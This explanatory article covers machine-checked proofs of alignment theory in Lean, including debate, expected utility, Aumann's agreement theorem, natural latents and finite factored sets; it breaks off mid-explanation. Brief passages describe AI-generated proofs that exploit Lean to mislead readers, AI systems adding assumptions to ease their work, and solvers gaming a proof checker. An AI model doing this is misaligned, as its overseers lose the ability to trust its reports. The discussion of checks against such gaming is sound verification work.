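# Formalizing logical induction, infra-Bayesianism and other alignment theory in proof assistants

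## What is a machine-checked proof, and which alignment theory already has one?

A machine-checked proof is a mathematical proof written in a formal language, in enough detail that a computer program can verify every step. Such a program is called a proof assistant, and examples include Lean, Isabelle, HOL4, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Agda. To formalize a result means to write its definitions, statement and proof in a proof assistant so that the program accepts them. *Introduction to Mathlib* (Rothgang, 2026) lists landmark formalizations, including the four colour theorem in 2005, Carleson's theorem on Fourier series in 2025, and the packing of spheres in eight dimensions in 2026, which was formalized partly with AI.

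Agent foundations is the mathematical study of idealized reasoning and agency. Researchers pursue it to help solve AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their makers intend. Their theorems are about reasoners that have not worked out all the consequences of their beliefs, agents much smaller than the world they have to model, and agents deciding whether to trust a smarter successor.

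Readers have to gather the proofs themselves. The *agent foundations* page on LessWrong, a forum, indexes posts on the subject, listing a 56-minute post by Vanessa Kosoy on her research programme alongside short questions and an 18-minute post by Marcus Ogren on a variant of infra-Bayesianism, a theory of reasoning under deep uncertainty. LessWrong's later 2026 listing also includes a link to a formal paper by Kosoy. The field has no obvious journal either. An essay on the same forum, also titled *Agent foundations*, describes the field as not really mathematics, whose theorems need not reflect anything real, and not really science, whose theories start from observed phenomena. Much of the checking is therefore left to commenters, and most of the results have never been through a proof assistant.

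### Statement, proof and kernel

Here is a complete theorem in Lean, the proof assistant behind all the formalizations described below.

```lean
theorem exists_larger (n : Nat) : ∃ m : Nat, n < m := by
  refine ⟨n + 1, ?_⟩
  exact Nat.lt_add_one n
```

The first line means that for every natural number n, there exists a natural number m such that n is less than m. Everything before `:=` is the statement, and `by` begins the proof. The second line uses n + 1 as m and leaves a placeholder, `?_`, for the proof that n is less than n + 1. The third line fills it with `Nat.lt_add_one`, a theorem from Lean's standard library that every natural number is less than itself plus one.

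*AIProver* (2026), a paper on autoformalization (formalization done largely by an AI system), explains that the statement is a type and the proof is a term of that type. Instructions such as `refine` and `exact` are tactics, small programs that assemble the term. The kernel, the small part of the proof assistant that everybody has to trust, then checks the finished term. *Type Checking in Lean 4* defines the kernel as the minimum machinery for constructing expressions in Lean's logic and checking them. This division matters when an AI system writes the proof, because the kernel should reject a bad term even though a tactic may contain bugs and a language model may produce nonsense.

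The kernel could itself have a bug, so several people have written independent kernels. The Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "mathlib"* runs them on all of Lean's main mathematical library, and the fastest listed rechecked it in 63 seconds.

People rarely write a long proof from top to bottom. They put the word `sorry` where a proof is missing, and Lean lets them continue as if it were there. A theorem can therefore look finished when it depends on a lemma in another file whose proof is still `sorry`. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* warns that the editor's check marks appear even then, since they show only that the kernel has accepted the current theorem. An axiom audit can find these gaps. An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof, and the command `#print axioms` lists every axiom a theorem depends on, with any hidden `sorry` shown as `sorryAx`.

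A clean audit of ordinary mathematics shows at most three names. Lean's manual gives their content:

- `propext`: two propositions that imply each other are equal.
- `Quot.sound`: related objects become equal when one passes to the quotient by the relation.
- `Classical.choice`: from the bare fact that a type has a member, one may obtain a member.

A fourth name, `Lean.trustCompiler`, means that compiled code calculated part of the proof, so the reader has to trust Lean's compiler as well as its kernel. Any other name is an assumption that somebody added, and the proof depends on that assumption being true.

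Lean can certify that a proof establishes the formal statement in the file, but it can't certify faithfulness, which is whether that statement means what the informal theorem was supposed to mean. *AIProver* leaves that question to a judge outside the kernel. Rothgang likewise points out that when a paper comes with certified proofs, somebody still has to review the definitions.

### Blueprints and the library

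Large formalizations usually begin with a blueprint, an informal proof that the organizers have split into lemmas small enough for one person to formalize, with a graph of how the lemmas depend on each other. *Lean Atlas* (2026) cites leanblueprint, the standard tool for making blueprints. According to Rothgang, all known proofs of the Carleson project's theorem are hard and technical, and many of the project's 28 contributors were undergraduates or worked outside analysis. They still produced between 35,000 and 40,000 lines of Lean, because a contributor needs to understand only one node of the graph at a time and can leave the rest to others and to the kernel. This makes blueprints attractive for a field with few specialists, but a specialist has to write the blueprint, and a terse forum proof may need a lot of expansion first.

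A project also needs a library. Mathlib, the main shared library of formalized mathematics for Lean, had 285,000 theorems, 135,000 definitions and 770 contributors in August 2026, by Rothgang's count. Lean generated many of the theorems and definitions automatically. Volunteers with expertise in each area review proposed additions, and 28 maintainers decide which to accept. Mathlib's definitions are meant to be general and to fit together, so that a proof about probability can use a theorem about topology without translating it first.

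A library prerequisite is anything a formalization needs that Mathlib lacks, so the project must build it. Mathlib's size is therefore a poor guide to how much work a particular theorem will take. A result about finite sets may need almost nothing new, but one about efficiently computable traders may need a theory of running time before anyone can state it.

Work that does not belong in Mathlib can go elsewhere. Reservoir is a registry of Lean packages, LeanPool collects significant projects and allows conflicting definitions, and Palomar indexes formalizations with clear main statements and a robust audit. Work on agent foundations, where definitions are still changing, would fit more easily in these than in Mathlib.

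### Checking a proof against a statement fixed in advance

An axiom audit is enough when the author is honest. The Lean manual distinguishes honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which exploit the system to mislead the reader, and it groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with the malicious ones. Because Lean is extensible, a file can change how Lean interprets the text of a theorem further down, and the familiar words may then stand for something easier to prove.

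*Comparator*, a tool from the Lean FRO (the non-profit that develops Lean), deals with this by separating the problem's poser from its solver. The poser writes a file called Challenge with the definitions and the theorem, and puts `sorry` in place of the proof. The solver submits a file called Solution with the same theorem and a real proof. Comparator builds both files in a sandbox and exports the results. It then checks that every definition used in the statement is identical in both files, that the proof uses only axioms from a permitted list, and that the kernel accepts the proof when Comparator replays it. The user can require a second, independent kernel to accept it too.

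In *Does anyone use Comparator?*, posted on the Lean community's chat in December 2025, Rute (2025) called the tool a beta version at best. The submission procedure for the benchmark *lean-eval* has since been built around Comparator. *SafeVerify* is another tool for matching a submission against a specification.

Comparator's documentation gives an example of what such checking cannot catch. Suppose the person posing a problem leaves a blank for the solver to fill with "true" or "false", and asks for a proof that the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to whatever fills the blank. The solver can write "the Riemann hypothesis" in the blank, prove the equivalence in one step, and pass every check. A human or some other verifier therefore has to look at how the blank was filled, just as a human has to be satisfied with the Challenge file. For alignment theory, this suggests a division of labour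 in which someone who knows the subject writes and defends a page or two of definitions, and an AI system can write the thousands of lines of proof.

### Debate, expected utility and agreement

By early October 2026, several results close to agent foundations had Lean proofs. The one closest to alignment practice concerns debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018. In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers before a human judge. In their idealized model, a judge with limited time can correctly judge any problem that a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, but only if the debaters have unlimited computing power. Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras removed that assumption in 2023 with a "doubly-efficient" protocol, in which both the debaters and the judge have limited resources. The protocol also covers randomized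 arguments, which may consult an oracle, a black box that gives random answers.

The main theorem requires the computation to be Lipschitz, meaning that a small change in the oracle's answer probabilities changes the probability of the final result by at most a fixed multiple of that change. Under that condition, an honest debater using the protocol can probably get a true claim accepted, and a dishonest one will probably fail to get a false claim accepted. Google DeepMind's *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization* (copyright 2023) proves this in Lean 4. According to its documentation, the formalization leaves out memory use and measures time only by counting questions to the oracle, so it doesn't count a debater's other computation. It also requires the Lipschitz condition only at one given oracle, whereas the paper requires it at all of them, which makes the formal theorem slightly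 stronger. The machine-checked proof therefore covers the protocol's correctness but only part of the claim that it is doubly efficient.

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem belongs to the decision theory on which agent foundations builds, and is the usual reason for describing a rational agent by a utility function. A lottery p assigns a probability p(x) to each outcome x. If an agent's preferences among lotteries satisfy four axioms (completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence), then there is a function u such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the larger expected utility Σ p(x)u(x). *From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) reports a Lean 4 proof of the existence and uniqueness of u for finitely many outcomes, and lists AI alignment among the applications.

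The Lean text that Li prints has a flaw in the continuity axiom. In the textbook version, if lottery p is strictly better than q and q is strictly better than r, then some mixture of p and r is strictly better than q and some other mixture is strictly worse. Li's version assumes only that p is at least as good as q, q is at least as good as r, and p is strictly better than r. Suppose p and q are both a car for certain, and r is a cash prize that the agent likes less. These lotteries satisfy Li's assumptions, so the agent must strictly prefer some gamble between the car and the cash to the certain car. But by the independence axiom, mixing in some chance of the worse prize makes the car strictly worse. The two axioms therefore contradict each other for any agent that has a strict preference.

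The only agent left is indifferent between all lotteries, so a constant utility function u represents its preferences. The printed theorem is therefore true but nearly trivial. An axiom audit would not reveal this, because the bad condition is a hypothesis of the theorem, not an axiom of Lean's logic. Comparator would also pass the proof if the Challenge file contained the same condition. Using strict preference in both places would fix the statement, but Lean would then have to accept a proof of the corrected version.

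Robert Aumann's 1976 agreement theorem is the most recent of the three to be proved in Lean, and the only one the business press has covered. Two agents start from the same prior probabilities and receive different information. If each agent's resulting probability for an event E is common knowledge between them (both know it, both know that both know it, and so on), the two probabilities must be equal. The argument is short when there are finitely many possible states, all with positive probability. Each agent's information divides the states into cells, and the agent learns only which cell contains the true state. Let C be the smallest set that contains the true state and is a union of whole cells for both agents.

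1. If it is common knowledge that the first agent's probability for E is a, then that probability is a in every one of the first agent's cells inside C. Averaging over those cells gives μ₁(E | C) = a, where μ₁ is the first agent's prior.
2. In the same way μ₂(E | C) = b for the second agent.
3. The priors are the same, so a = b.

Axiom Math's *Agree to Disagree* contains the formalization, written in Lean 4.28.0. Axiom Math builds AI systems for mathematics, and one of them, AxiomProver, produced the first proofs. People then cleaned up the main proof by hand. The proof of a second theorem, which weakens common knowledge to common belief with probability at least p, is AxiomProver's unedited output.

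Commentators disagreed about how much the formalization taught. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Economists have been teaching an unproven proof for 50 years*, reported on 1 June that the system had exposed a gap, and quoted Scott Kominers, the Harvard economist who worked with Axiom, as saying that Aumann's proof relied implicitly on more than people had realized. Aaronson, in *50 Years of Aumann's Agreement Theorem*, noted the Lean proof with interest but doubted in the comments that it had taught anything new about the common prior, since everyone had known for half a century that the theorem needs one. A reader, Michael Frank Martin, replied that the formalization shows the theorem needs less than a common prior, since μ₁(E | C) = μ₂(E | C) is enough.

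Martin is right, but the gain is small. By the first two steps above, those two numbers are a and b, so the weaker assumption is the conclusion in other notation. Aaronson's argument is the stronger one in this exchange, and the headline claims much more than the evidence supports. The formalization does supply reusable definitions and an exact account of which assumption each step uses. Axiom plans to put results of this kind into EconLib, a public library of economic theory that had not yet opened when Lichtenberg wrote. Definitions of priors, information and common knowledge would also be useful in agent foundations.

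Other related formalizations exist, probably more than anyone has listed, since over 9,000 GitHub repositories depended on Lean by June 2026. *Axiom-Audited Trustworthy Formalization of Game-Theoretic Commitment in Lean* formalizes a result about commitment in games and automatically checks the axioms behind all 56 of its declarations, so the build fails if an unintended assumption gets in. *Formally Verified Autoresearch for Analyzing the Expressivity of Multi-Head Attention* (2026) proves limits on what multi-head attention, a component of today's language models, can compute. An AI agent found its three main theorems in about nine and a half hours, working in ordinary mathematical language, and the Lean proofs came afterwards. In agent foundations itself, a theorem about natural latents was proved in Lean in 2026. Natural latents are variables that make several observables independent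 of one another and can be recovered from each observable.

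## How did a theorem about natural latents go from a wrong proof to a checked one?

John Wentworth and David Lorell developed the idea of natural latents to try to explain why different minds should end up with the same concepts. Two physicists may model a gas differently, but both will probably have a variable that behaves like temperature, because temperature accounts for what distant parts of the gas have in common. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when one agent can guarantee that its concepts translate into another agent's. One case they have in mind is translation between humans and AI systems.

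### Stochastic and deterministic latents

A latent is a variable in a model that isn't among the observed data. Let X and Y be two observables, say two batches of 1,000 flips of the same biased coin, and let Λ be a latent, say the coin's bias. Two quantities from information theory measure how close Λ is to being natural. The conditional entropy H(A | B) is the average uncertainty about A, in bits, for someone who knows B. The conditional mutual information I(A; B | C) is the average number of bits that B reveals about A to someone who already knows C.

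Λ mediates between X and Y if they are independent given Λ, and the mediation error is I(X; Y | Λ). Redundancy means that each observable carries the information in Λ by itself. Wentworth and Lorell have used two versions of this condition:

- A stochastic natural latent has small I(Λ; Y | X) and I(Λ; X | Y), so someone who has seen one observable learns almost nothing more about Λ from the other.
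- A deterministic natural latent has small H(Λ | X) and H(Λ | Y), so someone who has seen either observable knows Λ almost exactly.

The coin's bias mediates perfectly, since the flips are independent given the bias. After one batch, the second batch refines the estimate of the bias by only about half a bit, so the stochastic redundancy errors are modest. But 1,000 flips determine only the first digit or two of the bias, so H(Λ | X) grows with every further digit recorded. Rounding the bias to "mostly heads" or "mostly tails" keeps H(Λ | X) small, because either batch nearly always determines the rounded value. However, the rounded variable mediates badly because it misses much of what the batches share.

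Deterministic natural latents are more useful than stochastic ones. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* proves that, up to small errors, a deterministic latent is the smallest mediator, the largest redundant variable, and unique apart from relabelling. A stochastic latent is not unique, since adding irrelevant coin flips to it gives another latent that satisfies the conditions. But stochastic latents are easier to find in data, so the theory needs a result connecting the two kinds.

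Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that whenever a stochastic natural latent exists with errors of at most ε, a deterministic one exists with errors of at most Cε, where the constant C is the same for every distribution. This is easy to prove when the error is zero. The table of joint probabilities for X and Y must then split into blocks, with X and Y independent inside each block, and the block's label is a deterministic natural latent. With small errors, the blocks are no longer cleanly separated, so it is not obvious where to draw the boundaries between them.

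### The proof with constant 9

On 21 April 2025, Wentworth and Lorell offered $500 for a proof. On 22 August, they announced in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* that they had found one themselves, with a constant of 9.

The first half of the argument replaced the latent Λ with a new latent Λ′ drawn from P(Λ | Y). Λ′ is independent of X given Y, so one redundancy error becomes exactly zero. The other errors were supposed to grow to at most 9ε. The second half considered Pareto-optimal latents, for which no change can lower one error without raising another. If such a latent also has one redundancy error equal to zero, any of its values that overlap can be merged without increasing any error, and once all of them are merged, the observables determine the latent exactly.

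The bound of 9ε came from an earlier post, Wentworth and Lorell's *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* (2025). Every stochastic error above is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, D(P‖Q) = Σ P ln(P/Q), between the true distribution P and a distribution Q that satisfies the condition exactly. The proof went as follows.

1. Replace Λ by a variable that equals Λ with a small probability z and is otherwise a meaningless constant. This multiplies every error by z. A counterexample with large errors would therefore give one with tiny errors, and it is enough to prove the bound for tiny errors.
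2. When the errors are tiny, expand the KL divergence in a Taylor series and keep the second-order term, D(P‖Q) ≈ 2 Σ (√P − √Q)². The sum is the squared Euclidean distance between two vectors of square roots, which is called the squared Hellinger distance.
3. Use ordinary geometry. The resampled distribution lies three steps from the one it has to match, each of length at most about √ε. The total distance is at most 3√ε, and squaring gives 9ε.

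### The term that did not vanish

In October 2025, Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood reported in a comment that the second step fails. The next term in the Taylor series contains ((√Q − √P)/√P)³. This would vanish if Q approached P while P stayed fixed, but the scaling in the first step shrinks most entries of P and Q together, so the ratio stays the same.

Wentworth and Lorell at first replied that the flaw might not be fatal, because the whole expansion is multiplied by P, which does go to zero. The third-order term does go to zero, but the second-order term does so just as fast, so the relative error does not shrink. Suppose P gives some outcome a probability of zp and Q gives it zp/100, with all the remaining probability on one other outcome. For small z, the true divergence is about zp(ln 100 − 0.99), or 3.6zp, and the second-order formula gives 2(1 − 0.1)²zp, or 1.6zp. The true value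 is more than twice the approximation however small z becomes, and the discrepancy grows without limit as Q's probability for the outcome shrinks further relative to P's.

Gillen and Harwood also had a counterexample to the resampling theorem, in which the new redundancy error was more than 10 times the larger of the old ones. They soon found a family of examples in which this ratio goes to infinity, so the theorem would fail with any constant. After checking the code, Wentworth and Lorell put the chance that this was a fatal flaw for a large part of their theory at over 80%. The conjecture remained open, because the counterexamples concern only one way of building a latent, and some other deterministic latent might work.

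Wentworth and Lorell had already seen similar counterexamples in their numerical searches, but had blamed numerical error because almost all of the probability was on one outcome. Gillen was also convinced that his counterexample was a numerical error, and spent a day looking for the bug in his code. Wentworth and Lorell accepted that the example was real only after a symbolic calculation, which avoids most floating-point rounding. Numerical tests had therefore found the problem before anyone found the bad step in the proof, but people disbelieved the results because the proof seemed plausible.

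This argument would have failed at its second step in a proof assistant. Using a second-order approximation in Lean requires proving a bound on the remainder, and no adequate bound exists here.

### A repair with a different measure of error

The problem with the old theorem is that KL divergence is asymmetric. D(P‖Q) averages over outcomes under P, so an outcome that is rare under P but common under Q contributes little. The resampling theorem assumes that errors are small on average under the original distribution, but its conclusion is about errors averaged under the resampled distribution, where such outcomes may be common.

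In the same comment thread, Wentworth and Lorell proved a version that keeps the original average, with some help from a language model. Let Q and S be the distributions that each impose one redundancy condition, and let R be the result of imposing both in turn. Then D(P‖R) ≤ D(P‖Q) + D(P‖S). This holds because D(P‖R) equals D(P‖S) + D(S‖R), and D(S‖R) is at most D(P‖Q) since averaging over one observable cannot increase a divergence. But this bound still measures error from P, and the August argument needed error measured from the resampled distribution.

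*Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (Lorell, 31 October 2025) avoids the problem by switching to the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the average of two distributions' KL divergences from their midpoint. This measure is symmetric, and its square root obeys the triangle inequality, so the geometric argument works without a Taylor series. If the original latent has redundancy errors ε₁ and ε₂ and mediation error ε₃ in this measure, then resampling makes one redundancy error zero and leaves the other two errors at no more than (2√ε₁ + √ε₂)² and (2√ε₁ + √ε₃)². Both bounds are at most 5(ε₁ + ε₂ + ε₃).

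The printed proof also contains a slip. One lemma is stated for the distance between Q and R, but its proof bounds the distance between Q and S, which is the bound the next step needs. A reader can correct this without noticing, but Lean would reject the file until the author fixed it.

Lorell was unsure whether Jensen–Shannon was the right measure. KL divergence measures how much worse the wrong model is at predicting or compressing the world, and that loss is part of the reason to expect minds to favour natural latents. Jensen–Shannon divergence cannot exceed one bit, so it can't reflect a very large loss. The new theorem also repaired only the resampling step. The second half of the August proof used the KL errors, so the conjecture about deterministic latents remained unproved.

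### Evidence that the conjecture was true anyway

Gillen and Harwood kept working on the original form. They noticed that two kinds of simple deterministic latent are always available, a constant and a copy of one variable. A constant has no redundancy error, and its mediation error is the mutual information I(X; Y). A copy of X mediates perfectly, and its only error is H(X | Y). Likewise, a copy of Y has only the error H(Y | X). So there is always a deterministic latent whose error is at most the smallest of these three numbers.

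They then computed the best stochastic and deterministic latents for a family of distributions ranging from perfect correlation to independence. The best deterministic latent was a copy when the correlation was strong and a constant when it was weak, and its total error never appeared to exceed twice the best stochastic total. The conjecture would follow if every stochastic latent's total error were at least some fixed fraction of the three-way minimum.

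That strategy suits observables with two possible values each, a case Gillen and Harwood wrote about in a separate post, but it can't work in general. If X and Y each consist of one shared random bit and one private random bit, all three numbers equal one bit, yet the shared bit is a natural latent with no error. Choosing between copying and a constant would miss it, so a general proof needs a way to find such hidden structure.

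### The Lean proof

On 11 August 2026 Lorell announced a proof in Lean. He had spent about a month trying different ways of working with language models, which wrote formal statements and searched for proofs. The theorem is that there is a constant C such that for every joint distribution of X and Y over finitely many values, some function Γ of X and Y satisfies

I(X; Y | Γ) + H(Γ | X) + H(Γ | Y) ≤ C · [I(X; Y | Λ) + I(Λ; Y | X) + I(Λ; X | Y)]

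for every latent Λ. Lorell proved this with C = 1771. The number of possible values of X and Y can be as large as one likes without changing the constant. The theorem is also more general than the 2025 attempt, which had assumed that every combination of values has positive probability. Lorell published no prose version, since he considered the proof too ugly to read.

Stating the theorem requires little from Mathlib. When the variables take finitely many values, every entropy is a finite sum of terms of the form −p log p, and Mathlib has finite sums, real logarithms and the basic properties of the function −x log x. It also defines KL divergence for general measures. The proof needs more advanced tools. One later improvement uses Hölder's inequality and maximal correlation, which is the largest correlation that any function of X can have with any function of Y.

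One reader of the announcement worried in a comment that the AI might have proved something other than the intended theorem. A second reader shared the general concern, having seen AI systems add assumptions to make their work easier, and gave the best answer to it. Before Lorell's post appeared, this reader had written a formal statement of the same conjecture without AI. The reader connected Lorell's proof to this statement with a small amount of extra Lean and ran the result through Comparator. Two people had translated the conjecture independently, and one proof satisfied both translations. This is stronger evidence that the formal statement matches the conjecture than most formalizations have, and much stronger than a review by other language models, which another reader tried.

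Another reader's experience shows a further reason the kernel mattered. That reader had spent about two weeks on the problem with Claude Fable, an Anthropic model, which claimed a similar result with a large constant. When asked to formalize it, the model found flaws and patched them dozens of times. After a week the reader gave up, without knowing how much of the argument was valid.

### Better constants and more observables

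A contributor using Claude Fable soon reduced the constant to 698, and a later contribution reduced it to 96. Claude Opus 5, working for another reader, rebuilt the 698 version from a clean copy and found no missing proofs and only Lean's three standard axioms. It also found that the theorems meant for other people to use still had the old constant, 1771, because nobody had yet updated them.

Lorell's experiments had suggested that the best possible constant was about 1.838. A commenter thought this too low and posted a repository with a lower bound of 1.948.

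The theorem is useful only if its constant, C, is small enough. A trivial latent, which always takes the same value, has a total error of I(X; Y), so the theorem gives new information only if the stochastic errors add up to less than I(X; Y)/C. For the two batches of 1,000 flips, with every bias equally likely beforehand, the batches share a little under 4 bits and the bias has a total stochastic error of about 1 bit. The theorem would therefore help only with a constant below 4, and a bound of 1,771 or 96 bits is weaker than what the trivial latent already guarantees.

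The contributor who had been lowering the constant also proved a version for any number of observables, mainly with OpenAI's GPT-5.6, in which the constant depends on the number of observables. The contributor read and approved the formal statement, then realized that it concerned weak natural latents, which can be recovered from all the observables except any one of them. The intended theorem was about strong natural latents, which can be recovered from any single observable. The kernel had accepted the first version because the proof was correct, but the theorem was weaker than the one the contributor meant to state. An update to the repository covers both kinds of latent and the cases in between.

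### A stronger version that is false

The Lean theorem bounds a sum of errors, so the deterministic latent may mediate worse than the stochastic one as long as the total stays within the bound. A reader wanted a deterministic latent that mediates at least as well as the stochastic one and has at most a constant multiple of its redundancy error, but Claude Opus 5 found a counterexample to this version.

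Let X be a fair bit, and let Y be a copy of X that flips with probability 0.1. Someone who knows Y then has 0.469 bits of uncertainty about X, and X and Y share the other 0.531 bits. Let Λ equal X with probability 0.1 and a blank otherwise.

- The mediation error of Λ is 0.9 × 0.531, or 0.478 bits, because X and Y keep all their shared information whenever Λ is blank.
- Its redundancy error is 0.1 × 0.469, or 0.047 bits, because someone who knows Y learns something new from Λ only when Λ reveals X.

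To be admissible, a deterministic latent must have a mediation error of at most 0.478 bits. A constant latent has an error of 0.531 bits, so it fails. Any other deterministic latent divides the four possible pairs of values into at least two groups. If the pairs are the corners of a square, with neighbours sharing the same X or the same Y, any such division separates neighbours along at least two sides. Each separation adds 0.469/2 bits of redundancy error. The smallest error an admissible deterministic latent can have is therefore 0.469 bits, which a copy of X achieves, and this is 10 times the error of Λ. If Λ reveals X with probability 0.01 instead, the ratio is 100, so no constant factor can bound the ratio in general.

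The Lean theorem avoids this problem by using the sum of the errors. Λ has a total error of 0.525 bits, while a copy of X has only 0.469. The difference arises because a stochastic latent can use a coin to mix two options in any proportion, whereas a deterministic one must choose between them. The stronger version fails only narrowly, since this family of examples no longer refutes it if the deterministic latent is allowed to mediate worse by any fixed amount, or by any fixed factor greater than 1. The reader who wanted the cleaner theorem accepted the counterexample and began looking at a weaker version.

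### Does an unreadable proof teach anything?

One commenter asked Lorell why the problem was so hard, suggesting that the field might lack a theory that would make the proof short, or that the conjecture might be unnatural. Lorell had no idea. He hadn't studied the proof's details closely, which he described as both a drawback and an attraction of formalizing it, and he hoped that a simpler proof would explain more. Another reply suggested that a proof with a smaller constant would give more insight. If the true value is near 2, a proof with a constant of 500 probably relies on mechanisms that have little to do with the structure of the problem, while a proof of a nearly tight bound would have to follow that structure closely.

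The objection is right about this proof, but much of the theorem's value lies in being able to rely on it. In 2025 Wentworth and Lorell expected the result to be a foundation for nearly all their later work on natural latents, and they began building on it before anyone had found the error. People can now build on the checked version without understanding its proof. They can also stop searching for a distribution on which the ratio is unbounded. The theorem's importance is less certain, and the contributor who worked on the constants doubted that the problem matters much to the wider research programme compared with other open questions.

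### The theorems still on paper

The main theorems of the programme appear to have no Lean proofs as of early October 2026. In the 2025 paper, Wentworth and Lorell prove on paper that a mediator determines any redundant variable. For two observables, if Λ mediates between X and Y, and Λ′ is a variable that one can recover from either of them, then

H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ I(X; Y | Λ) + H(Λ′ | X) + H(Λ′ | Y).

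This follows from combining two standard inequalities. Given Λ, the information that X carries about Λ′ is at least H(Λ′ | Λ) − H(Λ′ | X). It is also at most I(X; Y | Λ) + H(Λ′ | Y), because Y nearly determines Λ′, so X carries little information about Λ′ beyond what it carries about Y.

The paper's second theorem is about guaranteed translation. Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X and Y, and each has a latent that mediates between X and Y. Alice can guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever his is, exactly when hers is a natural latent. If hers is natural, the inequality above gives the guarantee. Conversely, X and Y each trivially mediate between X and Y, so Bob's latent could be either one. For the guarantee to hold, Alice's latent must therefore be a function of X alone and of Y alone, which is the deterministic redundancy condition.

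An earlier version of the paper used stochastic latents, which gave weaker guarantees and needed an awkward caveat throughout. The forum post that introduced the new version, also called *Natural Latents*, appeared on 4 September 2025 and presented the August proof as a recent success. The paper's two theorems don't depend on that proof, so its flaw doesn't affect them. But the flaw did invalidate the argument that working with deterministic latents loses almost no generality, and Lorell's Lean proof restores that argument only where the stochastic errors are very small.

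## Are finite factored sets and Cartesian frames the easiest targets?

Natural latents and finite factored sets are both attempts to explain why some concepts are more basic than others. Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (a non-profit that works on agent foundations), developed finite factored sets to infer from data which variables come before others. His earlier theory of Cartesian frames describes an agent with a table of what happens under each of its options.

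Finite factored sets and Cartesian frames need little beyond sets and functions, so they are probably the easiest targets left in agent foundations. Cartesian frames are easier to define, but a machine check would add more for factored sets, whose central theorem has a much harder proof. Neither theory appears to have a Lean formalization as of early October 2026. A reader of Garrabrant's forum posts encoded one example in Avalog, an experimental theorem prover, and described the result as very basic.

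### Factorizing a four-element set

Judea Pearl's theory of causal inference starts from a list of variables and uses their statistics to infer which ones come first. In *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets*, Garrabrant (2021) wanted to start from the possible outcomes alone and consider every variable definable on them. Pearl's methods handle variables that are functions of one another badly, and many of these variables are.

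A variable on a finite set S amounts to a partition of S, a division into non-empty parts that don't overlap, with one part for each value. A factorization of S is a set of partitions, called factors, that work like coordinates. For any choice of one part from each factor, exactly one element of S lies in all the chosen parts. No factor can have exactly one part.

Let S be {00, 01, 10, 11}. Three variables divide it into two equal halves: the first bit, the second bit, and their XOR, which is 0 when the bits are equal and 1 when they differ. S has four factorizations:

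- a single factor with four one-element parts
- the first bit and the second bit
- the first bit and the XOR
- the second bit and the XOR

A set with a prime number of elements has only one factorization, a set of six has 61, and a set of eight has 1,681. Garrabrant lists the counts for sets of up to 25 elements, and they would make a good test of a formal definition. For example, a Lean user would naturally represent partitions as equivalence relations and exclude the relation that relates everything to everything. That is the only relation on the empty set, so this definition would give the empty set no factorizations, whereas Garrabrant's gives it one.

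### History and orthogonality

Given a factorization, the history of a variable is the smallest set of factors whose values determine it. Two variables are orthogonal if their histories share no factors. One variable is before another if its history is a subset of the other's.

If the two bits are the factors, the history of the first bit contains only that bit, but the history of the XOR contains both bits, so the first bit and the XOR are not orthogonal. They are still independent under the uniform distribution. Both are 0 only when the bits are 00, which has probability 1/4 = 1/2 × 1/2, and the other three combinations work the same way.

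This independence depends on the second bit being exactly fair. If the second bit is 0 with probability 0.51, the XOR is 0 with probability 0.51 when the first bit is 0 and 0.49 when the first bit is 1. *Factored space models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024) uses almost the same example but mistakenly biases the first coin, which leaves the two variables independent. None of the paper's theorems depends on this error.

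Conditioning is more delicate, because learning that an event E happened can link factors that were separate. Suppose E is the event that the bits are equal, so E = {00, 11}. Combining the first bit of 00 with the second bit of 11 gives 01, which is outside E. The history of X given E is therefore the smallest set C of factors that meets two conditions:

- Within E, the factors in C determine X.
- Taking the coordinates in C from one member of E and the remaining coordinates from another always gives a member of E.

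X and Y are orthogonal given Z if their histories are disjoint given every value of Z. The two bits are orthogonal, but not given their XOR, because given that the bits are equal (their XOR is 0), each has both factors in its history. This is the right result, since anyone who knows the XOR can work out one bit from the other.

Garrabrant proves several basic properties of these histories by quoting the condition about determining X but omitting the one about mixing. The missing condition is easy to supply each time, but Lean would reject the proofs without it.

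Orthogonality is useful because it lets one infer order. Suppose the data show that the XOR varies and is independent of the first bit. Suppose also that the independence is no coincidence, so the two are orthogonal in whatever factored set underlies the data. The second bit and the XOR together determine the first bit, so every factor in the first bit's history is in the history of one of those two. Orthogonality rules out the XOR's history, so all these factors are in the second bit's. By the same argument, the second bit's history also contains all of the XOR's. Since the XOR varies, its history contains at least one factor, and that factor is not in the first bit's history. The first bit therefore comes strictly before the second.

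The method fails when all four outcomes are equally likely. Any two of the three variables are then independent, but no factored set can make all three pairs orthogonal. The first bit would have to share no factor with the second bit or the XOR, although those two determine it. Garrabrant regards this as a major obstacle to one use he intended, inferring causal relations among mathematical sentences from the probabilities that logical induction assigns them before anyone has proved them.

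### The fundamental theorem

A distribution on a factored set is one in which the factors are independent, so the probability of each outcome is the product of the probabilities of its coordinates. Garrabrant's fundamental theorem is that X and Y are orthogonal given Z exactly when

P(x ∩ z) · P(y ∩ z) = P(x ∩ y ∩ z) · P(z)

for every distribution P on the factored set and all values x, y and z. This equation is conditional independence, written without division so that it still makes sense when P(z) = 0.

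The proof turns events into polynomials. For the two bits, let the variables a₀ and a₁ stand for the first bit's values, and b₀ and b₁ for the second bit's. Each outcome becomes a product (01 becomes a₀b₁), and an event E becomes Q(E), the sum of its outcomes' products. Replacing the variables with actual probabilities turns Q(E) into P(E). The argument then has three steps.

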